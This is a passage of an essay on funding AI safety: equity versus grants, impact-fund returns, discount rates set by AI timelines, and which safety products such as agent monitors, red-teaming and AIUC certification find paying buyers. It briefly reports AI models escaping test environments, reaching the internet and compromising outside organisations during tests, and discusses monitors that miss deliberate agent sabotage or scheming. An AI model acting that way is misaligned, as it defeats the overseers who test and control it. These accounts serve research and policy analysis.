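The seed round in the last section did $3.60 worth of good per dollar, so it beats granting the money now at either rate, even with no financial return. The crowded later round did only two cents' worth per dollar and falls short at either rate. If the donor's money only spares the seed company some delay, it does 60 cents' worth of good per dollar. The investment then falls just short at 20% (0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95) but passes easily at 5%.

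Recycling the money repeatedly increases the advantage of an investment that already beats granting now, but it can't make a worse investment beat it. If each dollar returns ρ dollars in today's terms, where ρ = R ÷ (1 + d)^T, then an endless series of equally good investments does b ÷ (1 − ρ) of good. That is more than g exactly when a single round of investing and then granting would be. At a discount rate of 20% and with b at 0.8g, one round does 1.15g of good and the endless series does 1.23g. The $4.75 million in the opening example looks impressive only because the sum ignores the discount rate.

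The formula applies to money that a donor has already set aside for charity, for instance in a foundation. For someone giving out of taxable income, the tax deduction also counts in favour of the grant.

### Failures, fees and the long wait

R is an average over all outcomes, and a few companies dominate it. If, for example, 65 of 100 startups return nothing, 25 return the investment, nine return five times as much and one returns 80 times as much, the average is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.5, and more than half of it comes from one company. A donor who backs ten startups with these odds has a 90% chance of not picking an 80-fold winner, and in that case gets back about 70 cents per dollar on average. Most donors who invest like this will have less to recycle than they started with, even though donors gain on average.

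A fund spreads the risk but charges fees. On the usual terms, it can invest only $80 of every $100 that investors put in. If the companies return 1.5 times what the fund invested, it receives $120. After the managers take their share of the profit, the investors get $116, so R drops from 1.5 to 1.16. To give investors 1.5 times their money, the companies would have to return about twice what the fund put into them.

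The table shows how much direct good an investment must do to beat both a grant now and ordinary investments returning 7%.

| Money returned (R) | Years (T) | Minimum b at d = 20% | Minimum b at d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10 | 0.58g | none |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.65g | 0.15g |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.76g | 0.29g |
| 1.16 | 8 | 0.73g | 0.38g |
| 1.16 | 10 | 0.81g | 0.50g |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00g | 1.21g |

The top row is the successful $50 million fund from the first section. At a discount rate of 20%, even that fund has to do more than half as much good directly as a grant would. A donor who thinks the rate is that high should choose companies mainly for the good they do directly and treat any profit as a bonus. At a rate of 5%, financial skill matters a great deal.

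### What impact funds have earned

An R of 1.5 is about right for ordinary venture capital but optimistic for impact investing. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds that started between 1995 and 2014. It counted a fund as an impact fund only if the fund stated a social aim alongside the financial one. On average, the impact funds returned 1.17 times the money invested and the traditional funds 1.51 times.

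Impact funds returned an average of 3.7% a year, compared with 11.6% for ordinary funds, partly because they invested in different years, industries and regions. After adjusting for these differences and for the funds' size and experience, Barber and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.7 percentage points a year. If ordinary funds earned 10% a year, a dollar invested in one would grow to $2.14 after eight years, while a dollar in an impact fund earning 4.7 points less would grow to $1.51.

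The medians are much closer, at 6.4% for impact funds and 7.4% for traditional ones. Exceptionally successful funds pull up the traditional average, including 22 funds from the late 1990s that earned more than 100% a year. Very few impact funds existed then. But the results look similar for funds from 2000 onwards, and the average is the right figure for recycling because the rare winners bring in most of the money.

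Barber and colleagues also tested whether investors accepted the lower returns on purpose. They estimated each fund's expected return, mostly from its managers' earlier results, and then looked at which funds about 3,500 investors chose. If investors pick an impact fund as readily as a traditional fund with a higher expected return, the difference between the two returns is roughly what they will give up for impact. That difference was 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year overall, and 3.4 to 6.2 for development organisations and foundations. Many investors therefore knowingly accept lower returns, though this doesn't tell us whether their doing so changed what any company did.

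These comparisons leave out risk. Venture funds tend to do well when the stock market does, so part of their return is a reward for market risk, which investors could also get by buying shares. *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* (Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau, 2022) separated out this part using the cash flows of 94 impact funds between 1999 and 2017. It found that impact funds were less sensitive to the market than venture funds. After adjusting for market risk, impact funds fell short of the public market by 45 cents per dollar invested, and American venture funds by 44 cents. Other private funds, matched by age, type and size, fell short by 31 cents, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference between them and the impact funds.

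Impact investors may give up little return compared with ordinary venture investors, but quite a lot compared with people who buy shares on the stock market. This makes investing in shares and donating the proceeds later a stronger alternative to impact investing.

I expect the two results to matter differently to different donors. A donor who supplies a small part of the field's money has little reason to avoid risk for its own sake, because one donor's bad luck hardly changes the total. For that donor, the plain multiples are the better guide to R. Low market risk is still an advantage, because so much of the other donors' wealth is in AI companies, and money that keeps its value in a crash is available when others can't give.

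Both datasets have gaps. Barber and colleagues had yearly returns for only 76 of their 159 impact funds. Jeffers and colleagues got about half of their data from funds that were willing to share their accounts, and they left out funds that openly accept lower returns. Jeffers and colleagues also cite a study by Cole and others in which one large impact investor beat the market by 15% over nearly seven decades. Cole and others attribute this to limits on the flow of money between countries, which are unlikely to help an investor in San Francisco.

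The bigger problem is that few of these funds resemble a fund for AI safety. Only 6% of the impact funds in Barber's sample focused on information technology, compared with 45% of the traditional ones, while 23% focused on Africa and 43% aimed to reduce poverty. Nearly a fifth focused on energy, where venture investors lost a lot of money on clean technology. A safety fund might do much better or much worse than 1.17, and there isn't yet a long enough record to tell which.

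### What sets the discount rate

For many donors, most of d comes from the chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives before the money comes back. After that, a safety grant may be useless because the problem is either already solved or no longer solvable. If the chance is the same every year, a donor who thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within four years gets a discount rate of about 19% from this alone. A 50% chance within 14 years gives about 5%. The two worked cases therefore roughly match a donor who expects transformative AI around 2030 and one who expects it around 2040.

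A constant yearly rate of loss is a simplification. The comparison depends on the total loss by the time the money returns. Someone who is sure that nothing decisive will happen before 2030, and nearly sure that something will by 2034, should see little harm in a three-year investment but a great deal in an eight-year one.

Growth in the field can raise or lower d. A researcher trained in 2027 can supervise others in 2029, and a new organisation may need years to earn the trust of governments and AI companies. Later funding can't make up for that lost time, which is a reason to give early. But a larger field also has more experienced founders and better ideas, so later money may fund better projects.

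Recent grants suggest that the field can absorb more money than it used to. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, more than half were made in 2026. It encourages grantees to consider bigger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for top talent. The extra computing may well allow research that was impossible before. The higher salaries are consistent with good people being scarcer than money, in which case an extra dollar already buys less than it did.

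### Money from AI company shares

The largest change in the supply of donations will probably come from Anthropic. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after a public offering at $83 a share raised about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Hardly any of this money went to people who might donate it. The company received $91.6 billion of the public offering (Anthropic, 2026), which left about $2 billion for the shareholders who sold.

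The donations will have to come from shares that founders and staff still own. The Associated Press values the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion, based on the offering price. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which added about $19 billion to the pledge's value. That gain is roughly ten times what the 13 funders in the first section expect to give in 2026, and a bad week on the stock market could erase it.

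Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. When employees donate shares, the company matches the gift with its own stock. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes a large non-cash expense for this giving in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. At the debut valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. But the fund may do little for outside safety organisations. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help with AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could do. It also explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because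 that research has commercial value too.

Nobody knows how much of the staff's giving will go to AI safety. Global health and animal charities are preparing for the same donors, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. If a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate of $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field's annual funding would be three times its 2026 level, and if half did, about eleven times.

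A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does a third as much good once spending has tripled. A tripling over eight years would add about 15% a year to d, before any allowance for better projects, and an elevenfold rise over the same period would add about 35%. On these assumptions, the coming donations matter as much to the choice between grants and equity as the arrival date of transformative AI.

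The money may take longer to arrive than one would expect from the share price. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. The Associated Press also reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. A funder that expects many others to arrive has good reason to spend faster.

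AI wealth also makes recycling less valuable than the break-even formula implies. The formula multiplies the average return by the average value of a later dollar, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. But a safety startup is most likely to sell for a billion dollars during an AI boom, when AI company staff also have plenty to give. Suppose a boom and a bust are equally likely. In a boom, the startup returns 2.5 times the money, and a later dollar does 0.2g of good. In a bust, it returns half the money, and a later dollar does 0.8g. Multiplying the average return of 1.5 by the average value of 0.5g gives a recycled value of 0.75g. The true figure is 0.45g, because most of the money comes back when each dollar does less good.

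A donor can reduce the loss from waiting by spending the returns on another cause. Coefficient's plan to pass its AI and biosecurity equity to the Against Malaria Foundation happens to have this effect. If a donor thinks that a dollar of bed nets in 2034 will do half as much good as a dollar of safety grants today, then $1.50 in returns is worth 75 cents of safety grants today. Spent on AI safety, it would be worth 35 cents at a discount rate of 20%. The investment then beats a grant if b is above 0.25g, but the returns no longer add to the money for AI safety.

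### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Grantmakers don't get their money back, but Manifund has tried to work out what early grants would have earned as investments. Its example is Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how a model's training data and design determine how it generalises. Manifund gets a hypothetical 53-fold return by dividing $32 million, or 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023.

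The division is correct, but it compares the sizes of two funding rounds, while an investor's return depends on the value of a stake. Manifund treats the ratio as a return by assuming that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary equity each year, so that its value grew in line with its fundraising. But each later round would then have diluted the early donors. If Timaeus had sold 20% a year, the 2023 donors would have kept 51% of their stake after the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, and their return would have been 27-fold.

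Accounting for dilution reverses one of Manifund's conclusions. Manifund values its regrantors' $143,000 investment at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme has cost so far. After dilution, the stake would be worth $3.9 million, less than the programme's cost.

Part of the $160 million is also conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the base counts, the return falls from 53-fold to 36-fold, or to 18-fold after dilution.

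The 20% share of the credit given to Timaeus is a guess. Manifund says roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, may deserve much of the credit. The return would be 133-fold if Timaeus deserved 50% of the credit and 13-fold if it deserved 5%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how much smaller the grant, or how much worse the research, would have been without Timaeus, and that can't be worked out from the number of founders who came from there.

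Even with a correct share of the grant, the regrantors would have no cash to recycle: they can't sell their part of Resolution, so their R is zero. The 53-fold return also doesn't measure impact, because the $160 million is what Coefficient pays for the research, and it would be the same if the research led nowhere. Coefficient could also have spent the money on something else. If Resolution is 10% better than the next-best use, Timaeus's $32 million share brought a gain of $3.2 million. That is about five times what donors gave Timaeus in 2023, which is still excellent but a tenth of the 53-fold return.

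Timaeus is also an unusual case, and Manifund admits that it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. In the invented portfolio of 100 startups above, the best company returned 80 times the money, while the average was 1.5 times. The result also depends on the date of the calculation. In 2025 Coefficient gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million, the smaller of which seems to match the $1,557,000 for operating expenses in Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. The same calculation using that year's $3.5 million would have shown a sixfold return.

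The case does show how early money can help larger funders find good teams. In August 2023 Timaeus was a plan for a six-month project. Small grants let it produce some research, which Coefficient could assess before committing millions. If a success is worth a gain of $3.2 million, donors could put $600,000 into each of five such teams, see four fail, and still end up slightly ahead. Seed investors reason this way, and the same reasoning works just as well for grants. Manifund would like to go further and let early donors sell their claims to later funders, an idea close to the impact certificates discussed in a later section.

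One reader of Manifund's post sent it to a donor who keeps everything in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that can hold investments for years. The donor does this so that the money grows faster than they give it away. At 7% annual growth, keeping the money invested makes sense only if the donor's safety discount rate is below 7%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years is enough to push the rate above 7%.

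## Which safety research paying customers can support

The break-even formula depends on how much good an invested dollar does directly, which for a company depends largely on its customers. If they pay enough, the company's safety work can continue for years after the donor's money runs out.

### What a customer will pay for

Customers pay for benefits they receive themselves. A bank will pay for a tool that stops its AI agents from leaking account data, because the bank would bear much of the cost of a leak. It has much less reason to pay for a tool that stops the same agents from helping a stranger design a virus, since nearly all the victims would be other people. Safety research is also often a public good, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it's hard to keep people from using it. For example, once a researcher publishes a better way to detect deception,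 every AI company can use it for free.

Suppose a monitoring tool costs $2 million a year to build and maintain. It saves 100 companies $50,000 each, and the seller can charge half of that, so the seller takes in $2.5 million and covers its costs. Now suppose a research project also costs $2 million and is worth $50 million to the world, ten times as much as the tool, but saves each of five AI companies only $300,000. Even if the researchers could keep the result secret and charge each company the full amount, they would take in $1.5 million and lose $500,000.

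Revenue can therefore sustain safety work under three conditions:

1. There is an identifiable buyer, someone with a budget who is worse off if nobody does the work.
2. The seller can charge for the benefit, which means that people who don't pay can't get it and that nobody gives away something equally good.
3. The work transfers, so that methods built for today's customers also reduce risks from much more capable systems.

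A company can do very well by meeting just the first two conditions, but a donor who worries about advanced AI should care about it only if it also meets the third. If the company earns $20 million a year and spends a tenth of that on research that transfers, its customers pay for $2 million of safety research a year.

### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks that some products meet all three conditions. *The case for AGI safety products* defines them as products that meaningfully increase the safety of AGI and are also profitable. Hobbhahn is less sure that the argument holds for superintelligence than for AGI (AI that can automate safety research). It goes roughly like this:

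1. AGI will come from a version of today's methods: transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models), a lot of pre-training, and reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks.
2. Much of what makes current systems safer will therefore also work on AGI.
3. Some problems that many customers have, such as agents that leak private data, share solutions with the most dangerous problems, such as an AI system that schemes against its developer.
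4. A company that improves its product for customers therefore also learns how to make AGI safer, and market feedback lets it learn quickly.
5. Demand will grow as AI takes over more of the economy. IT security is about 5–10% of the IT market, and AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share.
6. AI will do more of the safety research itself, which requires a lot of computing. Hobbhahn expected that it would be possible to spend $10–100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that venture investors supply such sums faster than donors.

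Hobbhahn calls the second step "a very load-bearing assumption". People who think AI safety mostly needs theoretical progress should reject it, such as those who put their hopes in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. So should anyone who expects AGI to work very differently from current models. Hobbhahn answers that some tools depend little on how a model works. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may fail if that reasoning stops being readable, but the model will probably keep using code and other interfaces that people can read.

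The third step looks weaker than the second. Hobbhahn describes two ways ordinary and extreme problems can overlap. Both may need the same breakthrough, such as an interpretability method that works on any kind of failure, or the same solution may help with both, as when access controls that keep out human intruders also limit what a misaligned model can reach. But customers mostly give feedback on failures that are common and easy to see.

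Say a customer's agents carry out a million tasks a year, make careless mistakes in 1,000 of them and deliberately sabotage one. A monitor catches 95% of the mistakes and has a 20% chance of catching the sabotage. Raising that chance to 90% increases the expected number of failures caught from 950.2 to 950.9, which no customer will notice. Market feedback could therefore produce a monitor that is excellent at catching mistakes but poor at catching sabotage. This is less of a problem for access controls because they don't need to recognise anybody's intentions. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for a safety product, but admits that this hasn't yet been confirmed in practice.

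One commenter on the essay, who was also thinking of building monitors, worried that they would mainly make AI more reliable for business, leading companies to deploy more of it and making AI development more profitable. Apollo replied that faster programming outside the AI labs does little harm, and that its monitors are unlikely to advance frontier AI when hundreds of people at the labs already work on that full-time. Another commenter welcomed the same effect as a "negative alignment tax", meaning alignment work that makes AI more valuable, so that companies want to pay for it. The commenters disagree about whether wider use of somewhat safer AI is good, which a company's sales can't settle.

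### Six fields compared

Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, looked for such products before Hobbhahn did. In late 2023 he posted a list on the Effective Altruism Forum of ideas that for-profit alignment companies could pursue. They included software for testing language models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), audits, monitoring, test environments for agents, security software and interpretability tools. Ho thought the ideas about agents were a bit early because GPT-4 couldn't plan well enough for most valuable work, an obstacle that has since largely gone. He also guessed that companies would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, which is close to Hobbhahn's figure. We can't tell from either figure how much of the money would go towards preventing catastrophes rather than embarrassing chatbot mistakes.

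The table covers most of Ho's fields and adds two, insurance and hardware verification. The last column is a judgement, and Hobbhahn would probably rate monitoring higher.

| Field | Main buyers | Product | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | AI labs, companies that deploy AI, governments | Tests and simulated attacks | High for misuse, uncertain for deception |
| Monitoring of agents | Companies that deploy agents | Software that flags or blocks harmful actions | Moderate |
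| Interpretability | AI developers, companies that must explain decisions | Tools that show what happens inside a model | High if the methods work |
| Computer security | Almost any company | Access controls, searches for weaknesses | High |
| Insurance and standards | Companies that sell AI agents | Certificates and cover for losses | Moderate for accidents, low for catastrophes |
| Hardware verification | Governments | Evidence of where AI chips are and what they run | High |

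The best evidence of demand for testing comes from Alice. It tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere by attacking them before release, and sells companies software to test and monitor the AI they use. In August 2026 it announced that it was nearing $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions (Alice, 2026). It also reported that its AI business had grown by more than 500% in two years and that it worked with eight of the ten leading AI labs.

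The $100 million covers the whole company, though. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) reports that Alice began in 2018 as a trust and safety vendor for consumer platforms, but not how much of its revenue now comes from AI. If half does, its AI clients pay about $50 million a year, up from about $8 million two years earlier. Even if only a fifth does, they pay $20 million, up from about $3 million, which would still be a substantial business.

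Alice bases its test cases on years of watching fraud rings, extremist networks and other people who abuse technology. People will attack more capable models too, so this work should apply well to misuse of those models. It is much less relevant to models that pursue their own aims.

Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities and behaviour under attack, is smaller but closer to the frontier. CTech's *We're aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that several seven-figure contracts made the 40-person company profitable in 2025, "almost by accident" in its founders' words. They had started by offering to solve AI labs' problems for free, and many of the people they worked with later became senior decision-makers. Ho warned, though, that any company selling evaluations would compete with nonprofits that give them away, so it has to offer something they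 don't, such as speed or a large private collection of attacks.

The evidence is thinner for monitoring. Pluto Security, which protects companies' AI applications and agents, already had more than 40 business customers when it came out of stealth in October 2026 with $42 million in funding, according to Beinsure's *Pluto Security raises $42 mn to secure enterprise AI apps and agents* (2026). Its sales show that companies will pay to keep agents under control, but not that they will pay to detect scheming. Ho expected most of what customers monitored to be mundane.

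Interpretability has a less obvious buyer. Ho suggested giving the software away and charging businesses for security, support and services, or selling it to companies that need to explain their models' decisions, perhaps because a regulator requires it. But a lender, for example, may only need an explanation that satisfies its regulator, which is a much lower standard than finding a hidden aim in a model. If interpretability methods work, many should carry over at least partly to other kinds of model. Goodfire is the main test of whether anyone will pay enough for them.

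Computer security easily meets the first two conditions. RunSybil, whose AI agents hack into companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures (Goldman, 2026). Hobbhahn thinks that security work often transfers completely, because it depends on what a system can access and who uses it rather than on how the model works. The same product does far more for safety at an AI lab, where a thief could copy a frontier model, than at a shoe shop, but a dollar of revenue from either is worth the same to the seller.

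Hardware verification means checking where AI chips are and what people do with them. A government that restricts chip exports might want chips that report their location, and two governments with a treaty on AI might want proof that neither is secretly training a forbidden model. The methods would transfer well across AI models because they check the hardware. But much of the potential revenue depends on laws and treaties that don't exist yet, so a company that starts now may need a patient investor or a grant until they do.

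### AIUC: a standard, an audit and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells a safety standard, an audit and insurance together. Its founders explained why in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An insurer needs a standard to tell good risks from bad ones, and a standard needs an audit because companies will otherwise just declare that they meet it. Insurance gives the auditor a reason to be strict. The founders' model is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin started in Philadelphia in 1752, which wrote building rules and inspected homes because it had to pay when houses burned down.

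AIUC's typical customer is a company that sells AI agents to large businesses. A bank that wants a customer service agent asks the seller for a report under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. The seller pays for it, generally a five- or six-figure sum per year, and the process has several steps:

- AIUC compares the product with the standard and estimates the work needed. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements under six principles.
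- Auditors examine the seller's policies and safeguards, then attack the product. It may fail up to 25% of the time on some kinds of attack.
- The seller adds protections and AIUC tests again. Failure rates often drop by 90%, so 25% would become 2.5%.
- The seller gets a certificate for one year and has to undergo new tests every quarter.
- Insurers use the test results to estimate how often failures will happen and how much they will cost, because they have few records of past losses.

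ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with a live insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the policy covers failures such as an agent giving a customer wrong information.

AIUC clearly has a buyer and something to charge for, but the size of its market is less certain. When AIUC launched in July 2025, founders of AI startups had mixed reactions to its certificate, according to *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025). Investors have been keener. AIUC started with $15 million from a group that included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*), and *Startup Funding Watch* (The CODEW, 2026) reports another $40 million in September 2026. A month later, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification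 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but neither the investment nor the partnership is revenue.

The fall in failure rates is also less reassuring than it sounds, because AIUC's founders reported it on a podcast whose host had invested in the company, and it mostly measures resistance to attacks that AIUC already knows about. The host mentioned research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, replied that tests change every quarter and that the market decides how much assurance is enough. That is sensible for a business, but the market will support only enough assurance to protect its customers.

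Limits on insurance payouts give insurers less reason to prevent the largest harms. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5,000 of it. A 5% annual chance of a $1 million data leak costs the same insurer an expected $50,000 a year. An insurer that wants to save money will therefore put ten times as much effort into preventing the leak, even though the catastrophe's expected harm is twenty times as large.

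Kvist agrees that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks and points to American nuclear power as an example. Nuclear operators must buy insurance, and the government takes on liability above a cap, which Kvist puts at $15 billion. The government benefits because insurers do some of the inspecting. This could work for AI, but the insurer would again have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

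AIUC had the same difficulty when it wrote AIUC-1. It consulted more than 500 people, and most topics caused little argument. The most controversial question was whether to test for harms to society, such as a product that lets people carry out much larger cyberattacks. Individual buyers didn't worry much about such harms, but AIUC included the tests because one bad incident could set back the whole industry. That is a reason for the industry to pay for the tests, but not for any particular customer to.

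Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave good ratings to bad bonds because the issuers paid them. AIUC does have an answer to this problem. Insurers will pay it according to the profit on the policies, so it loses income if certified agents cause large losses. This gives it a reason to be honest about failures that lead to claims. The incentive doesn't cover failures that would never lead to claims, and AIUC's main income is still a fee from the company it is judging.

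### Work without a buyer

Hobbhahn acknowledges that much safety research shouldn't be done in a company. This includes almost all theory, such as agent foundations and proofs about what AI systems can and can't do. Anyone can use a published theorem without paying for it, and if it matters only for systems that don't exist yet, nobody has a budget for it today. A theory group that needed revenue would have to work on something else.

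Most research on AI governance benefits people but has no paying customers. A study of how to write a good law on frontier AI may help everyone in a country, but the officials who use it expect to get it for free. The companies that could afford to pay for the study often have a stake in its conclusions, so their funding would make it less convincing.

Negative results are hard to sell for a different reason. Suppose a team shows that a promising way to detect deception doesn't work, and 20 other teams would each have spent $100,000 finding this out. Publishing the result would save them $2 million. But the other teams can't know what the result is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to buy it. A company that has the result may even prefer to let its competitors waste their money. Grants suit this work because a funder can require publication.

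Findings that embarrass customers are the hardest to support with customer revenue because they may be very valuable to the public but hurt the business of the company that publishes them. If a testing company earns a fifth of its revenue from one AI lab and finds that the lab's newest model deceives users, it may lose the contract if it publishes the finding. It can still tell the lab privately, and the lab might fix the problem, but regulators, other labs and the public would not learn about it.

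Customers sometimes publish such findings themselves. After its competitor OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in which Claude had got onto the internet during tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the decision was its own. Testing companies can also publish results about the whole market, which is less risky than publishing a finding about one important customer. For example, a benchmark from Alice found that half of the outputs from 14 image generators were unsafe.

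A donor who wants such findings published can fund an evaluator that doesn't need AI companies' money. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes independent evaluation as a young, growing field without shared standards. Fathom is a nonprofit that accepts money from philanthropists but not from corporations, including AI labs.

### Businesses that stay small

Some useful safety work can cover its costs without becoming large. Hobbhahn's examples include advising companies on managing AI risks, advising governments, and research that would be profitable on a small scale but wouldn't attract investors. Each new client needs more hours from experts, so costs grow almost as fast as revenue. Hobbhahn suggests doing such work in a small consultancy, a nonprofit or a division of a larger organisation that can afford to lose money on it.

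Equity is an awkward way to fund a consultancy. Suppose a donor invests $1 million for a 10% stake, and the firm then makes a steady profit of $1 million a year and pays it all out. The donor gets $100,000 a year and needs ten years to recover the money, if the firm lasts that long. At a safety discount rate of 20%, even an endless series of these payments is worth only $500,000 today. The investment still beats a grant if the firm does more than half as much good per dollar as the grant would, but few ordinary investors would wait ten years just to break even. A founder who needs only a few months' salary before the first contracts may be better off with a small grant.

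### How procurement, liability and regulation create demand

Procurement is creating demand for safety work fastest. A large company's purchasing department can refuse to buy an AI agent that has no certificate, and then the seller has to pay for an audit whether or not its founders care about safety. Lovable, which lets people without technical training build software, got its AIUC-1 certificate to satisfy such departments. But these departments ask about risks to their own company, so the demand they create still favors work that benefits the buyer over work that benefits the public.

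Liability has a similar effect when insurers stop covering AI by default. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to limit what they pay for AI-related claims. Without coverage, a company with a 2% yearly chance of losing $5 million because of its AI agents bears an expected cost of $100,000 a year that its insurer used to carry, which gives it a reason to pay for safeguards.

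New insurers are starting to cover the risks of AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized firms, and *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports on another new company. But most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still in policies not designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026).

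Liability creates demand for preventing the harms people sue over. S&P Global's example of a very large AI claim is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. A company that wants to avoid a similar settlement will hire copyright lawyers rather than alignment researchers. Courts also can't make a company pay the full cost of a catastrophe if that cost exceeds what the company is worth.

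Regulation can create buyers for safety research. If a law required every frontier model to pass an outside test for scheming, AI labs would have to pay for one even if no customer had asked. But a lab that buys a test only because it has to will look for the cheapest one it can pass, so the law would also need to specify who may test and what counts as a pass. Ho pointed out that investors also face the risk that governments will do the audits themselves.

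Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC co-founder, favours policies that promote a market in outside audits but opposes broad protection from lawsuits for companies that sign up to a standard. Dattani criticises SB 813, a Californian proposal of this kind, for not forcing the companies that create risks to take responsibility for them. AIUC has an interest in this position, since a company with less to fear from the courts has less reason to buy insurance. The argument is still right, because legal protection in return for a certificate would increase demand for certificates while weakening the incentive to make them meaningful.

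### Dependence on a few AI labs

The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are often of the newest models, which only a few companies make. Ho thought the labs were a small market with potentially large contracts, and Irregular's seven-figure deals suggest this was right. If a company sold $3 million of tests a year to each of ten labs, its annual revenue would be $30 million. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reported estimates of Alice's value from $700 million to nearly $1 billion, or roughly seven to ten times its revenue. At the same multiple, the company selling to ten labs would be worth $210–300 million. That would be an excellent result for a donor, but many venture funds would want the company to sell to ordinary businesses as well, which may pull its research away from the newest models.

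Having few customers also weakens a seller's position. A company with ten equal customers loses a tenth of its revenue if one leaves, and a lab that dislikes a tester's price or conclusions can hire its own staff to do the testing. The market for testers can be concentrated too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The labs blamed a misconfiguration.

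Governments and donors can widen the market by becoming customers. Irregular, for example, already works for the British government. A donor could pay a testing company $500,000 to run a test that no lab has ordered, using publicly available models, and publish the results. The company would earn revenue and gain experience without needing a lab's approval, and the donor would get research that the labs had no reason to buy. The payment would be a grant in economic terms, but the company might never have qualified for one.

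## How investors and grantmakers shape research agendas

Suppose donors and investors back 100 safety companies. Eighty sell only safety tests, while the other 20 also sell products that make AI models more capable. Within five years, 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 have closed. Companies with capability products now make up 56% of the field, up from 20%, although no company changed its plans. Someone who looked only at the survivors might well blame mission drift, a gradual move away from the founders' or funders' original purpose.

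Funders influence research through selection (which projects get money), drift (how projects change once they have it) and survival (which projects get enough to continue). A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a charter that binds a company to its mission can limit drift but can't keep the company in business.

### A model of selection

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. Each proposed project has a safety value and revenue prospects, both of which follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). We measure both in standard deviations, so about two thirds of projects lie within one unit of the average on each measure. The correlation between them, r, is 0 if revenue prospects are unrelated to safety value and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

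The top tenth of a normal distribution lies about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. If an investor picks the top tenth of projects by revenue prospects, their safety value is therefore, on average, this far above that of all projects:

1.75 × r

A grantmaker tries to pick projects directly by their safety value, but has to guess it. If the guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, the same formula applies with 0.5 in place of r. The last column of the table gives the chance of picking an outstanding project, one whose safety value is three standard deviations above average. Only about one project in 740 has a higher safety value.

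| Who chooses | Correlation with safety value | Average safety value of the chosen tenth | Chance of picking an outstanding project |
|---|---|---|---|
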